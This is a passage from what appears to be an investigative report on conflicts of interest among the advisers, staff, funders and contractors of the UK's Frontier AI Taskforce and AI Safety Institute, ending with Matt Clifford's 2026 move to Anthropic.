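The public register also omitted Clifford's place on the advisory board of an AI investment fund at Hakluyt, a corporate advisory firm, according to Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*. Clifford said the role was unpaid and that he had attended no meetings and advised no AI company. The same article reported that he had told DSIT about the role, so the department may be responsible for the omission.

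One entry concerns a relative of Clifford's who was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI but does not develop it. The relative had "recently" been on secondment to DSIT, which had ended by the time of the entry. The register does not name the relative, the team or the dates, so it does not show that a member of Clifford's family worked on the summit.

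### The financial links with Hogarth

Clifford was an investor in Plural, Hogarth's venture capital firm. He also owned shares in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chaired, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recorded in Hogarth's register.

By early 2025, the vice-chair of the Institute's advisory board had therefore invested some of his own money with a firm that its chair helped to run. The start dates of both investments are unknown, so this may not have been true in 2023.

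These links would connect Clifford to a developer only if Plural had invested in one, and the registers do not show that it had. They matter more for how well the two men could check each other. An advisory board is useful partly because its members can tell the chair he is wrong, which is harder when he manages their money. Investors in British technology companies often hold stakes in each other's ventures, but in a public body the overlap was worth disclosing at the time of the appointments, even though neither investment would necessarily have affected a decision about AI safety.

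### Whether the summit role had conditions

The register contains detailed conditions for Clifford's 2025 post as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, but none for his summit role. In September 2024, someone made a freedom of information request for Clifford's declarations for the AI Safety Institute and for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a plan for using AI in the British economy that he reviewed for the new Labour government. They also asked for letters from July and August 2024. The request did not mention the summit, so DSIT's reply, *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024), does not show whether his summit role had conditions.

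The reply does show that DSIT had agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations" for the 2024 review. The February 2025 register does not include these, so a role could have had conditions that the register does not list. As vice-chair of the board, Clifford was also subject to DSIT's normal conflicts of interest policy, but what it required of him in practice is unknown.

Clifford had taken a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, according to Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023). The sabbatical would have kept him away from the company's daily business, but he would still have owned his shares. He also had little time between the two jobs. On Wednesday 8 November he told MPs that Friday would be his last day and that he would then return to "private sector life".

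The 2025 terms dealt with this kind of return. Clifford had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions and could not advise its companies in AI and related fields. Both limits continued for ten weeks after he left, unless the Permanent Secretary confirmed that he had no confidential information of commercial value. He stepped down at the end of July 2025 for family reasons, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025), so the limits would have run until October. A similar break would have made sense in 2023, when he returned to an investment firm within days of negotiating over models that developers had not yet released. DSIT has not said publicly that it imposed one.

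### Three posts at once

When Clifford became vice-chair of the advisory board on 7 September 2023, he was already the summit representative and chair of ARIA. The Frontier AI Taskforce presented this overlap as "coordination".

There was a practical case for this. The summit relied on the Taskforce's demonstrations, and the second day's agreement on testing built on access three developers had already promised. Someone who knew both teams could stop them making different demands of the same companies.

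But it also meant that a developer could discuss the summit and the future of British testing with the same person, whose other job was investing in start-ups that might become the developer's customers. It made disagreement inside the government less likely too. Clifford told MPs that "we" were not asking developers for their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because testers only needed the kind of access the public would have. This was both a negotiating position and a judgement about what good testing requires. When different people handle negotiation and testing, the testers can complain that the negotiator has asked for too little. The arrangement weakened this check but did not remove it, because Hogarth, the Taskforce's researchers and Black could still have objected.

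Clifford's ARIA post had less to do with the summit. The government specified that he would represent the Prime Minister "in a separate capacity" from his work there. According to Clarke, however, Clifford had arranged Sunak's meeting with Altman through people he knew at ARIA.

Clifford's register dates his advisory board membership from 3 November 2023, the day after the summit ended. It omits the previous eight weeks, when he held both his summit role and a seat on the Taskforce's advisory board. By the register's date, he had been on the new Institute's board for five days when he told MPs he was returning to private life. He also still chaired ARIA. In 2025, DSIT wrote in his terms as AI Opportunities Adviser that it did not expect that role to conflict with either of these posts, and asked him to tell the Permanent Secretary if he believed a conflict had arisen.

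## Former AI company staff in the Taskforce

Hogarth's and Clifford's ties to the industry came mostly from investing, but several people who guided or carried out the technical work had worked for the developers whose models the Taskforce wanted to test. The Taskforce named at least four of them in its first eight months, and by May 2024 two of those four were research leaders at the AI Safety Institute.

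### Who had worked for which developer

| Person | Job at a developer | Departure | Role in the British work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI | End of January 2021 | Advisory board, from September 2023 |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Led the safety evaluation of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code | Date not established | Led the work of a partner firm, Trail of Bits, from September 2023 |
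| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI | 2023, for the Taskforce | Joined in October 2023; Chief Technology Officer by May 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Led safety teams at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind | Early 2024, from DeepMind | Research Director, announced in February 2024 |

Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. METR, the testing group once called ARC Evals, says in its profile *Paul Christiano* that he ran the alignment team. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote that he had left OpenAI at the end of January and now worked full-time on his own non-profit. He joined the advisory board more than two and a half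 years after leaving OpenAI.

Irving was still working at DeepMind when the government announced his appointment, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), which also reports that he had earlier spent two years at OpenAI. Hogarth (2024) adds in *AI Safety Institute*, the unit's third progress report, that Irving had jointly led a team at Google Brain, another of Google's AI laboratories. Irving gives the same account of his jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind in *Why I joined AISI*.

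The information about Leung's and Khlaaf's careers comes from the Taskforce's own reports. The Taskforce had a reason to present new colleagues favourably, but little reason to invent past employment at OpenAI. Leung's work at OpenAI had focused on the regulation of frontier AI, international governance and safety protocols for future models, so she had already worked on many of the Taskforce's questions from a developer's side. Khlaaf worked for Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm that the Taskforce brought in to study how advanced models could affect computer security, and never became an official herself.

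In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce described researchers as having "experience from" DeepMind and Microsoft but did not give their names, jobs or leaving dates. The phrase could mean an internship or ten years on the staff. Nobody outside the government can check these careers or tell how many people the Taskforce was describing.

### Why the government hired from the companies

Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that leading academics had left universities over the previous decade because start-ups could raise the money to build larger systems. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, who gave evidence with him, agreed that most of the cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories. Hogarth said the government needed people who knew how to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular task, to find out how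 much it could help a hacker. Testers who can't do this may underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

He measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI.

| Date | Researchers | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023, after 11 weeks | 10 | Over 50 years |
| End of October 2023 | Not published | 150 years |
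| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not published |

The one researcher in June was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to advise the Technology Secretary. The figure covers only DSIT, so other parts of the British state may have had such experts too. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor at the same hearing, suspected that much defence work on AI was already under way.

The ten researchers in September had about five years' experience each, and the 23 in early 2024 had about seven. Hogarth did not explain what counted as a year in frontier AI, or how many of those years people had spent in companies. His choice of measure also favoured recruits from companies, because a unit that judges itself by years of frontier experience will tend to hire from the places where people can get it, and by his own account those were mostly companies.

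The government could not match what those companies paid. Hogarth told the peers that the private sector was offering people ten times as much to stay. He gave no salaries and did not say whether the figure included shares, so it is best treated as a rough estimate from someone trying to hire these people. The Frontier AI Taskforce said in October that researchers also valued the companies' prestige and the chance to learn there. It hoped to compete "on mission" instead.

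The pay gap probably affected who joined the Taskforce. Someone who accepts a tenth of the pay is likely to believe strongly in the work or to have enough money already, and a researcher from a successful AI company may have that money from its shares. The gap also gives people a reason to go back. To use invented figures, an official who earns £90,000 and could earn £900,000 at a developer has a lot to lose by making enemies there, even if she has no plans to leave.

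### What a former employee brings

DSIT's published registers for Hogarth and Clifford list shareholdings, outside posts and some of their relatives' interests. If DSIT's staff declarations covered similar interests, they would have recorded only some of a former employee's ties to an AI company.

| What the person brings | How it could affect the work | Would a declaration catch it? |
|---|---|---|
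| Technical skill | Makes tests better, but perhaps closer to those the companies already run | No, and it is why the government wants the person |
| Knowledge of the company | Helps officials see through a weak excuse for refusing access | Only the old job, which is on the CV anyway |
| Friendships | Make it easier to get access and harder to give bad news | Usually not |
| Retained shares | Gain or lose value with the company | Yes, if the person lists them |
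| Prospect of returning | Discourages the person from offending a future employer | Not before there is an offer to declare |

Friendship is the hardest of these to judge because the government benefits from it too. The Taskforce relied on companies to give it access voluntarily, so an adviser on good terms with them was useful. Christiano told TIME that his "reasonable relationships" with people at OpenAI and Anthropic had made it particularly easy for his non-profit to test their models, though he thought the companies would have wanted the tests anyway.

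In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, a former OpenAI employee wrote that many researchers felt able to criticise AI companies honestly only to a few people they trusted. A company might, for example, become less keen to collaborate or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. The commenter also wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so that companies would share confidential information. These pressures do not depend on owning shares and would apply equally to a government tester.

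The post itself was about a more formal restraint, an agreement never to criticise OpenAI that the company had asked departing staff to sign. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, reported that anyone who refused could lose all the shares they had earned, and that those who signed were forbidden even to admit the agreement existed. According to Business Insider, Sam Altman confirmed the clause on shares in May 2024 but said that OpenAI had never used it and would remove it. OpenAI then released at least some former staff from the ban on criticism.

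The post does not establish whether Leung or Christiano had signed. Irving said he had not. No public evidence shows that anyone in the Taskforce was under such an agreement in 2023, but a declaration would have been a poor way to find out, since anyone who obeyed the agreement could not have mentioned it. The agreement may also have mattered less than it sounds, because the commenter who described the companies' informal power had signed one and later learned from legal advice that it was probably unenforceable.

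### Retained shares

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which employees earn gradually and can normally keep when they leave, though selling them may take years. The same commenter, who had ties to METR, wrote that OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and did not let the commenter donate the shares instead. The commenter sold all of them in 2023 to avoid a real or perceived conflict with METR's work. It isn't clear whether the sale came before METR's partnership with the Taskforce began that September.

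A researcher who had left a developer in 2021 could therefore still have owned part of it in 2023. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reported that DSIT did not respond when asked whether Christiano had kept a financial interest in OpenAI. DSIT answered none of the publication's questions, including one about what its conflicts policy meant in practice, so its silence is not evidence about Christiano in particular.

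Christiano's dates at OpenAI do not show whether he held shares either. Another former employee commented on the LessWrong post that they had received none because OpenAI was still purely a non-profit when they worked there in 2017. Christiano joined that year but stayed until 2021, by which time staff could receive shares. He may have had none, or he may have sold, given up or kept those he had.

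If Christiano kept any OpenAI shares, he presumably told DSIT, because the Taskforce had promised that all appointments would follow the department's normal conflicts policy. The lack of public disclosure is still a weakness. DSIT eventually published a register of interests for Hogarth, but the public had no way to find out whether Christiano owned part of OpenAI, his former employer, even though he advised the same unit on how to test models like OpenAI's. One sentence in the September report could have told the public that he had no shares or had agreed not to advise on OpenAI, without revealing what any shares were worth.

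Even less is public about the staff of partner firms. The Taskforce's promise covered "appointments", and the Taskforce did not explain what Khlaaf or anyone else at a partner firm had to declare. There is no public evidence that she kept an interest in OpenAI.

### Two ways of leaving OpenAI

Suppose DSIT had two candidates for an advisory post who had both led safety research at OpenAI and owned no shares in it. Their declarations of interests would look the same, but their reasons for leaving might make them very different advisers.

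Christiano seems to have left OpenAI on good terms. He told TIME that he left mainly to return to theoretical research, which suited him better. He also had less reason to stay because several colleagues were leaving to found Anthropic at about the same time. He nonetheless said in the same interview that AI companies would need outside pressure to adopt responsible policies, and that it would help to have people who were not seen as "lab partisans".

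Jan Leike, who was never part of the Taskforce, also helped lead OpenAI's safety research. He resigned in May 2024, and Business Insider quoted his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An adviser who had left a company with such a complaint would probably trust its assurances less and ask for stricter tests, but might also read too much into an ambiguous result or go easier on a competitor they thought behaved better.

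Irving's independence is harder to judge. According to comments on the LessWrong post, he publicly criticised OpenAI, his former employer, during the fight over Altman's job in November 2023, a few months before he joined the Institute. He was working for Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, at the time, so the criticism may suggest independence from OpenAI but is weak evidence of how he would treat Google's models.

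By August 2026 Irving had left the government. He told Tom Reed, in an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, that none of the heads of the AI companies wanted to hear the argument for slowing down on their own, and he thought governments should already have slowed the race to build more powerful AI. What he said in 2026 is only weak evidence of how he judged a test in 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that years at OpenAI and DeepMind must make a researcher friendly to the industry.

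An official who reads "OpenAI, 2017 to 2021" on a CV knows which company to ask about, but not whether the person is likely to be lenient or hostile towards it. To find out, the official would have to look at why the person left and, later, at the advice they gave.

### The alternatives in 2023

If the government had relied more on academics, the Taskforce would still have had industry links, though looser ones than a salary. Gal kept his Oxford post when he joined, so his career did not depend on a developer. But university researchers had much less computing power than the companies, and many had company ties of their own. Lawrence held a chair named after DeepMind and had worked for Amazon. Chris Summerfield, the Oxford neuroscientist who became a Research Director alongside Irving, had begun to collaborate with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Byline Times reported that Mila, Bengio's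 institute, had received a total of $10 million from Google, starting in 2016.

Lawrence asked the peers why the Ministry of Defence wasn't doing the security work, and pointed out that the Pentagon ran the American equivalent. Security officials would have been further from the companies and would have known much more about how attackers behave. Hogarth agreed that the state had such experts, and put several on the advisory board. But he argued that they had never worked with people who understood the models, which had left the companies to judge the security risks by themselves.

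Contractors would have been quicker to bring in, and the Taskforce used them heavily, with more than 20 partner organisations by February 2024. But a contractor's expertise leaves when the contract ends, and Hogarth's main aim was to build expertise inside the government. Contracting also did not avoid involving the developers' former staff, since one of them led the Taskforce's work with Trail of Bits.

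The government could have hired fewer people from AI developers, but it would have struggled to do the work without any. The two research leads it named in September 2023, Gal and Krueger, were both academics. By May 2024 the AI Security Institute listed four research leads, two of whom, Leung and Irving, had come straight from companies whose models it might test.

The case for keeping people out of particular tests was strongest for former AI company staff. Hogarth announced Irving's appointment in the same report as the start of testing on unreleased models from leading companies. The reports that introduced Irving and Leung do not mention a break between jobs or a promise to stay out of tests on their former employers' models. The Institute may have made such arrangements privately. With 23 researchers, it could probably have assigned an OpenAI or Google model to people who had never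 worked at that company, and said so publicly.

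## Safety organisations as advisers and partners

The Taskforce could turn to non-profits for people who understood advanced AI but did not work for the companies that built it. By the end of October 2023 the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Four were commercial firms, and most of the others were non-profits that studied the dangers of AI or how society should govern it. Most of these non-profits already had ties to AI developers, however. One had tested unreleased models for them, and several depended on funding from a donor that had once given OpenAI $30 million.

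### The work they did

ARC Evals, now METR, had the most technical job. The Frontier AI Taskforce planned to work with it before the summit on risks "just beyond the frontier", meaning those from models somewhat more capable than any that companies had released. Redwood Research, a small Californian AI safety laboratory, would also contribute, as would Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their team at RAND, a large American research organisation best known for its work on defence.

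The Center for AI Safety funds and carries out research on large-scale risks from AI. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, and his team would help the Taskforce "interface with and enable the broader scientific community", but Hogarth did not explain what this involved. If it meant suggesting which scientists officials should talk to, Hendrycks could have influenced the advice the government heard even without testing any models.

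The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to the Taskforce to design tests of AI's effects on society. In October, Hogarth listed recent publications by his researchers and partners, including the organisation's work on "publicly sourced constitutions", which are principles that members of the public help write for an AI model to follow. He did not say whether an AI developer had taken part in the work.

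The Frontier AI Taskforce announced two more partners that month. Apollo Research studied how people might lose control of AI systems, for example if a model only appeared to share its developers' aims. OpenMined, a non-profit, was building software to help governments and researchers work together on safety. The Taskforce also brought in Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, who had led a machine learning ethics team at Twitter. She was to develop the Taskforce's work on AI's social effects, so not all the outside experts were concerned mainly with catastrophes.

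Some of the Taskforce's researchers had experience from Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, so it was partly choosing partners its staff already knew. Christiano's position was more awkward because he sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, which ARC Evals belonged to. The board had no announced power over partnerships, and there is no public record of whether he took part in choosing ARC Evals. DSIT could have asked him to stay out of decisions about it, as it kept Hogarth out of purchases from companies he had invested in, but there is no public sign that it did.

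### Contracts

No 2023 contract values seem to be public for ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, RAND or the Collective Intelligence Project. Contracts Finder (2023), a government website for public contracts, lists one with the firm Trail of Bits that began on 24 July, six weeks before Hogarth announced the partnership. Two more followed in September. Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts, lists one with another firm, Faculty.

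The AI Safety Institute later gave contracts to research organisations as well. Find Tender's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) records one with Rethink Priorities, an American non-profit that was not among the Taskforce's 11 partners. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*, an entry in a commercial database of public contracts, records another with RAND's European arm.

| Organisation | Work | When | Value | Source |
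|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Tests of AI's hacking abilities | 24 July to 21 August 2023 | £164,700 | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | The same | 4 to 18 September 2023 | £88,000 | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | The same | 18 September to 30 October 2023 | £406,100 | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | AI safety research | Announced in October 2023 | £487,325 | Find a Tender |
| Rethink Priorities | Tasks for testing AI systems | February 2024 | £155,012 | Find a Tender |
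| RAND Europe | Ways to monitor AI risks to vital infrastructure | After the Institute's 2025 change of name | £348,959 | Stotles |

Contracts Finder covers central government contracts above £12,000 from this period, according to a minister's answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). It should therefore include notices for any contracts above that value that the five organisations had in 2023. If it has none, they may have worked for less or for nothing, or DSIT may have failed to publish a notice. DSIT (2024) also released monthly lists of its payments above £25,000 for August to December 2023, which should include any payments of that size to the organisations.

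The Taskforce's wording does not settle whether its partners had contracts. An October announcement, reprinted in Dean's (2023) *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*, referred to "new contracts" with Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, whereas Hogarth's September report described ARC Evals and the others as partners. But Hogarth also called Trail of Bits a partner, and it already had a contract by then. DSIT published its contract with Rethink Priorities, a non-profit, so a practice of not publishing contracts with non-profits cannot explain any missing contracts.

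If the five organisations were not paid for their work, their donors were in effect paying for some of the British government's research. That would make it more important to know who the donors were.

### ARC Evals and access to unreleased models

Before it worked with the British government, ARC Evals tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's then-unreleased systems for "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model with this ability can obtain money or computing power, copy itself on to other machines and get round obstacles without human help.

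An unreleased model normally runs only on computers that its developer controls. The developer therefore decides whether a tester gets access, to which version and for how long, and can refuse to let the tester train the model further. ARC Evals had no legal right to such access or further training, so it already needed the companies' goodwill before it advised a government.

The Taskforce did not mention whether OpenAI or Anthropic had paid for the tests, but ARC Evals would have depended on them either way.

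This dependence gave ARC Evals a reason to be tactful with the companies, though not necessarily lenient. Its results were useful to the companies only if outsiders trusted them, and a tester that passed every model would soon lose that trust. The dependence may have had more effect on ARC Evals' methods. If a company lets a tester question a model but not train it, the tester becomes very good at designing questions, and a government that takes the tester's advice copies the approach. The government may then ask the company only for permission to question the model, even though nobody lobbied for this.

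There is no public evidence that ARC Evals' advice had such an effect. The Taskforce's plans are evidence against this, because it was arranging enough computing power for its researchers to train models further and study their inner workings. The partnership might even have made ARC Evals less dependent on the companies, because they had promised the government access and would have found a government harder to refuse than a small charity.

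### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to The Citizens. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time, was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens cites the relationship disclosures on Open Philanthropy's page about the grant. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center.

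Open Philanthropy gave a very large sum to OpenAI, which employed one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. This was a conflict of interest, even though Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships. But the grant was made six years before the Taskforce existed. It gave Open Philanthropy no shares to profit from, and it gave OpenAI no control over how Open Philanthropy spent its money afterwards.

Open Philanthropy supported the Taskforce's partners more recently. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund many of these grants, lists $4,025,729 for the Center for AI Safety in April 2023. In October, Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1,866,559, which it called an "exit grant" to cover about a year of the organisation's costs (quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*). The Center for AI Safety was therefore about to lose a major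 donor while it was helping the Taskforce prepare for the summit.

RAND received $10.5 million in the same month, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had discretion over the money and divided it among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research to inform policymakers about new technology and security. None of these was specifically for the British work. The gift came a month after the Taskforce named RAND as a partner, so it cannot be the reason the Taskforce chose RAND, although Open Philanthropy had already given RAND support in April.

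Open Philanthropy had also funded the Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research before 2023. At least four of the five organisations therefore shared a donor with OpenAI. OpenAI could have influenced them through that donor only if Open Philanthropy cared about OpenAI's interests and let this affect its grants. There is no public evidence that it did either in 2023.

The connection to Anthropic is stronger because it involves ownership. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so he stood to gain if the company did well. A 2017 grant to OpenAI would not have given him a similar financial interest. Someone who feared losing Open Philanthropy's support might have hesitated to criticise a company he partly owned, though nobody has shown that this happened.

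OpenAI's non-profit gave the Center for AI Safety, one of the Taskforce's partners, $333,333 for safety research in 2024, according to Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles American tax filings. The Taskforce had by then become the AI Safety Institute, so the donation cannot have been an advance reward for anything the Center said in 2023. But a declaration that the Center had received nothing from OpenAI would have been out of date within about a year.

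### Krueger, Bengio and Mila

Campaigners and journalists sometimes describe a grant to a researcher's laboratory as if the researcher had personally received the money. The Citizens lists five grants, totalling $2.34 million, that David Krueger, the Cambridge academic who advised on the Taskforce's research programme, "has received". Open Philanthropy made two, of $1 million and $250,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. The Citizens links all five grants to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

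Funders usually pay research grants of this size to the academic's university, which spends the money on students, staff and computing. The Citizens does not separate grants to Krueger himself from grants to his university, so its list does not show how much, if any, became his own income.

A grant to a laboratory can still affect the person who runs it. If Krueger needed more money to keep his students, he had a reason to stay on good terms with his funders. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had a link to a developer. Most of its grant money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had led the 2021 investment in Anthropic. But the fund itself was not a developer, and its grant did not give Krueger a financial stake in Anthropic.

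Krueger had studied under Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. He helped arrange a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy to Mila, according to The Citizens. The grant was to the institute, which has many researchers, and was not a payment to Krueger or Bengio.

Google's support for Mila also went to the institute. The Citizens gives three amounts.

| Start | Amount | Period |
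|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $4.5 million | Three years |
| 2020 | $4 million | Three years |
| 2022 | $1.5 million | Not stated |

The Citizens does not specify whether these are Canadian or American dollars. The 2020 grant may have been ending or have just ended when Bengio joined the advisory board in September 2023. Google owned DeepMind, whose models the Taskforce wanted to test, so a developer had directly funded an adviser's institute. This was a weaker tie than a salary, because Bengio was also a very highly regarded professor who could have found work without Google's help. But the institute he led might have wanted another grant.

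Bengio co-founded Element AI, a company that developed AI for businesses, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio, and he stayed on as a research adviser. The Taskforce's short biography of him did not mention this tie. ServiceNow sells software to British public bodies, but it was not one of the developers that had promised the Taskforce access to their models.

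In 2025 DSIT gave Mila a £720,000 contract to find and pay people to work on the next International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's risks that Bengio chairs. DSIT awarded the contract without competition, arguing in Find Tender's *International Resource* (2025) that the writers had to answer to Bengio and that only his own organisation could arrange this. Mila, which had taken money from Google, would therefore be paying people to write about the risks of systems like Google's. Officials had prepared a conflicts assessment, but the notice does not include its findings, so readers cannot see whether officials considered the Google funding.

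### Payment, shared donors and shared beliefs

Calling a safety organisation "linked to Big Tech" may mean that a developer pays it, that it shares a donor with a developer, or that its staff think like some of the developer's staff. Accounts or contracts can establish a payment, and lists of grants can reveal a shared donor. Comparing people's beliefs requires looking at what they have argued for.

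| Organisation | Money from a developer | Donor in common with a developer | Beliefs in common with developers' safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | None known, but it needed their models | Open Philanthropy | Strong concern about extreme risks |
| Redwood Research | None known | Open Philanthropy | Strong concern about extreme risks |
| Center for AI Safety | From OpenAI's non-profit, in 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Strong concern about extreme risks |
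| RAND | None known | Open Philanthropy | Some teams; RAND studies much else |
| Collective Intelligence Project | None known | None known | Some overlap, but more interest in giving the public a say |
| Mila (through Bengio) | From Google, from 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Bengio shares the concern; the institute's work is much broader |

Mila is the only organisation here known to have received funding from a developer before the summit, and it was not one of the Taskforce's partners. ARC Evals had no known payment from developers but probably depended on them more than Mila did, since Mila could carry on much of its research without Google. A rule that covered only payments would have applied to Mila but missed ARC Evals.

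### Whether a shared belief is a tie to a company

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio, so safety researchers and company leaders took the same public position on this question.

Policies that would harm the companies' interests are more revealing. Two months earlier, Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The heads of the three companies did not sign. They agreed with him that the danger was serious, but a pause would have stopped them from building their next products. Bengio's support for a pause is hard to explain as loyalty to Google, despite what Google had given his institute.

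Views on binding rules are less useful for telling the two groups apart. Christiano thought companies would need outside pressure to adopt responsible policies, and the developers at Bletchley agreed only to voluntary tests. But Sam Altman had told American senators in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. A rich company may also welcome a rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, so someone who supports regulation is not necessarily independent of the industry.

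Sharing a belief with a company's staff is therefore not by itself a tie to the company. A researcher can agree with Anthropic's safety team about the dangers of AI and still want the government to stop Anthropic training its next model. A shared belief is more like a tie when it leads someone to favour a particular developer. For example, an adviser who thinks that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that the most careful company should build it first, would want that company to succeed, much as a shareholder would, and might judge its models more leniently in a test.

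DSIT could make sure that people with different views worked on the same questions, even if it could hardly have asked every adviser which company they hoped would win. Chowdhury and the Collective Intelligence Project gave the Taskforce some of this variety, and its demonstrations at Bletchley covered four subjects, including societal harm.

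## Later moves from these posts to AI companies

In 2023 Clifford helped persuade nine developers, including Anthropic, to let governments test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic hired him as its managing director of international affairs. It had already hired Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister he had represented in those talks, as a paid adviser. The two appointments may lead people to suspect that Anthropic was repaying favours, or that the men had hoped for such jobs while they were still making decisions about the company.

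### How Clifford came to leave ARIA

In a letter to the Commons science committee on 18 September, the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), said officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They considered whether he could also remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder. In August they agreed conditions with the interim Permanent Secretary of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), the new department responsible for ARIA. The conditions were that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and that safeguards would stop the company gaining from what he learned at ARIA.

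Clifford's new job became public on 2 September. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, objected two days later. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign from ARIA and announced it the next day, saying he did not want the job to become "a distraction" from the agency's work.

Accounts differ on how freely Clifford chose to resign. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. In a reply to Tom Darling, one of his critics, Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign. Both could be true, since public criticism can make a post uncomfortable without any minister asking for a resignation. But he had planned to stay and had the department's approval, so it is hard to explain his change of mind without the criticism.

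In the statement Stan quotes, Clifford also said he had finished his first full term at ARIA in August. The end of that term gave the government a natural opportunity to replace him as chair, after officials knew about Anthropic but before the public did. However, the date of the decision on his second term is not public, so the government may already have promised it to him by 31 July.

Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement. He said that Jonathan Reynolds, the Business and Science Secretary, had asked him to (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). McDonald wrote that BIST would begin the search during the two months to 6 November, but named no successor. There was no sign of an appointment by early October.

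The conditions for these last two months look stricter than the ones officials agreed in August. Clifford must now also stay out of decisions about the wider AI sector that would disproportionately help Anthropic. ARIA may not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remains, and it must report to the department every fortnight on how it is applying the conditions. However, McDonald only summarised the August version, so the full texts may have been more similar than they appear.

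The ban on partnerships is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check whether ARIA has signed a partnership, but not whether Clifford has kept a promise not to use what he knows.

### Whether recusal could have worked

In its defence, Anthropic said that Clifford would recuse himself from anything involving the company, and that he had agreed this with ARIA and the business ministry. It added that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). This reasonably answers the concern that Clifford would steer grants to his new employer.

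It is less convincing about access to information. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, Darling (2026) pointed out that ARIA's chair sees confidential details of British companies that Anthropic might want to buy, and named four start-ups that Anthropic had recently bought. A chair can learn which young companies are doing well without voting. Darling believed Clifford would keep this access for another six months, but the actual period was two months.

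Recusal also becomes less practical as the subject covers more of an organisation's work. Onwurah wrote in her letter to the AI minister, which the House of Commons published, that much of ARIA's research involved AI or relied on it. A chair who recused himself from every discussion of AI would miss much of the agency's work. If he stepped out only when Anthropic was named, he would still help make decisions that affect its competitors and customers.

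Clifford's new job made the overlap more awkward. Anthropic told The Stack that he would join a policy and global affairs team of 70 and help the company keep "productive relationships with governments in every region". He said he would lead its work with governments outside North America, including Britain's. Onwurah called this "a global lobbying role". Clifford's explanation was that people everywhere wanted a say in how AI was built and used, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

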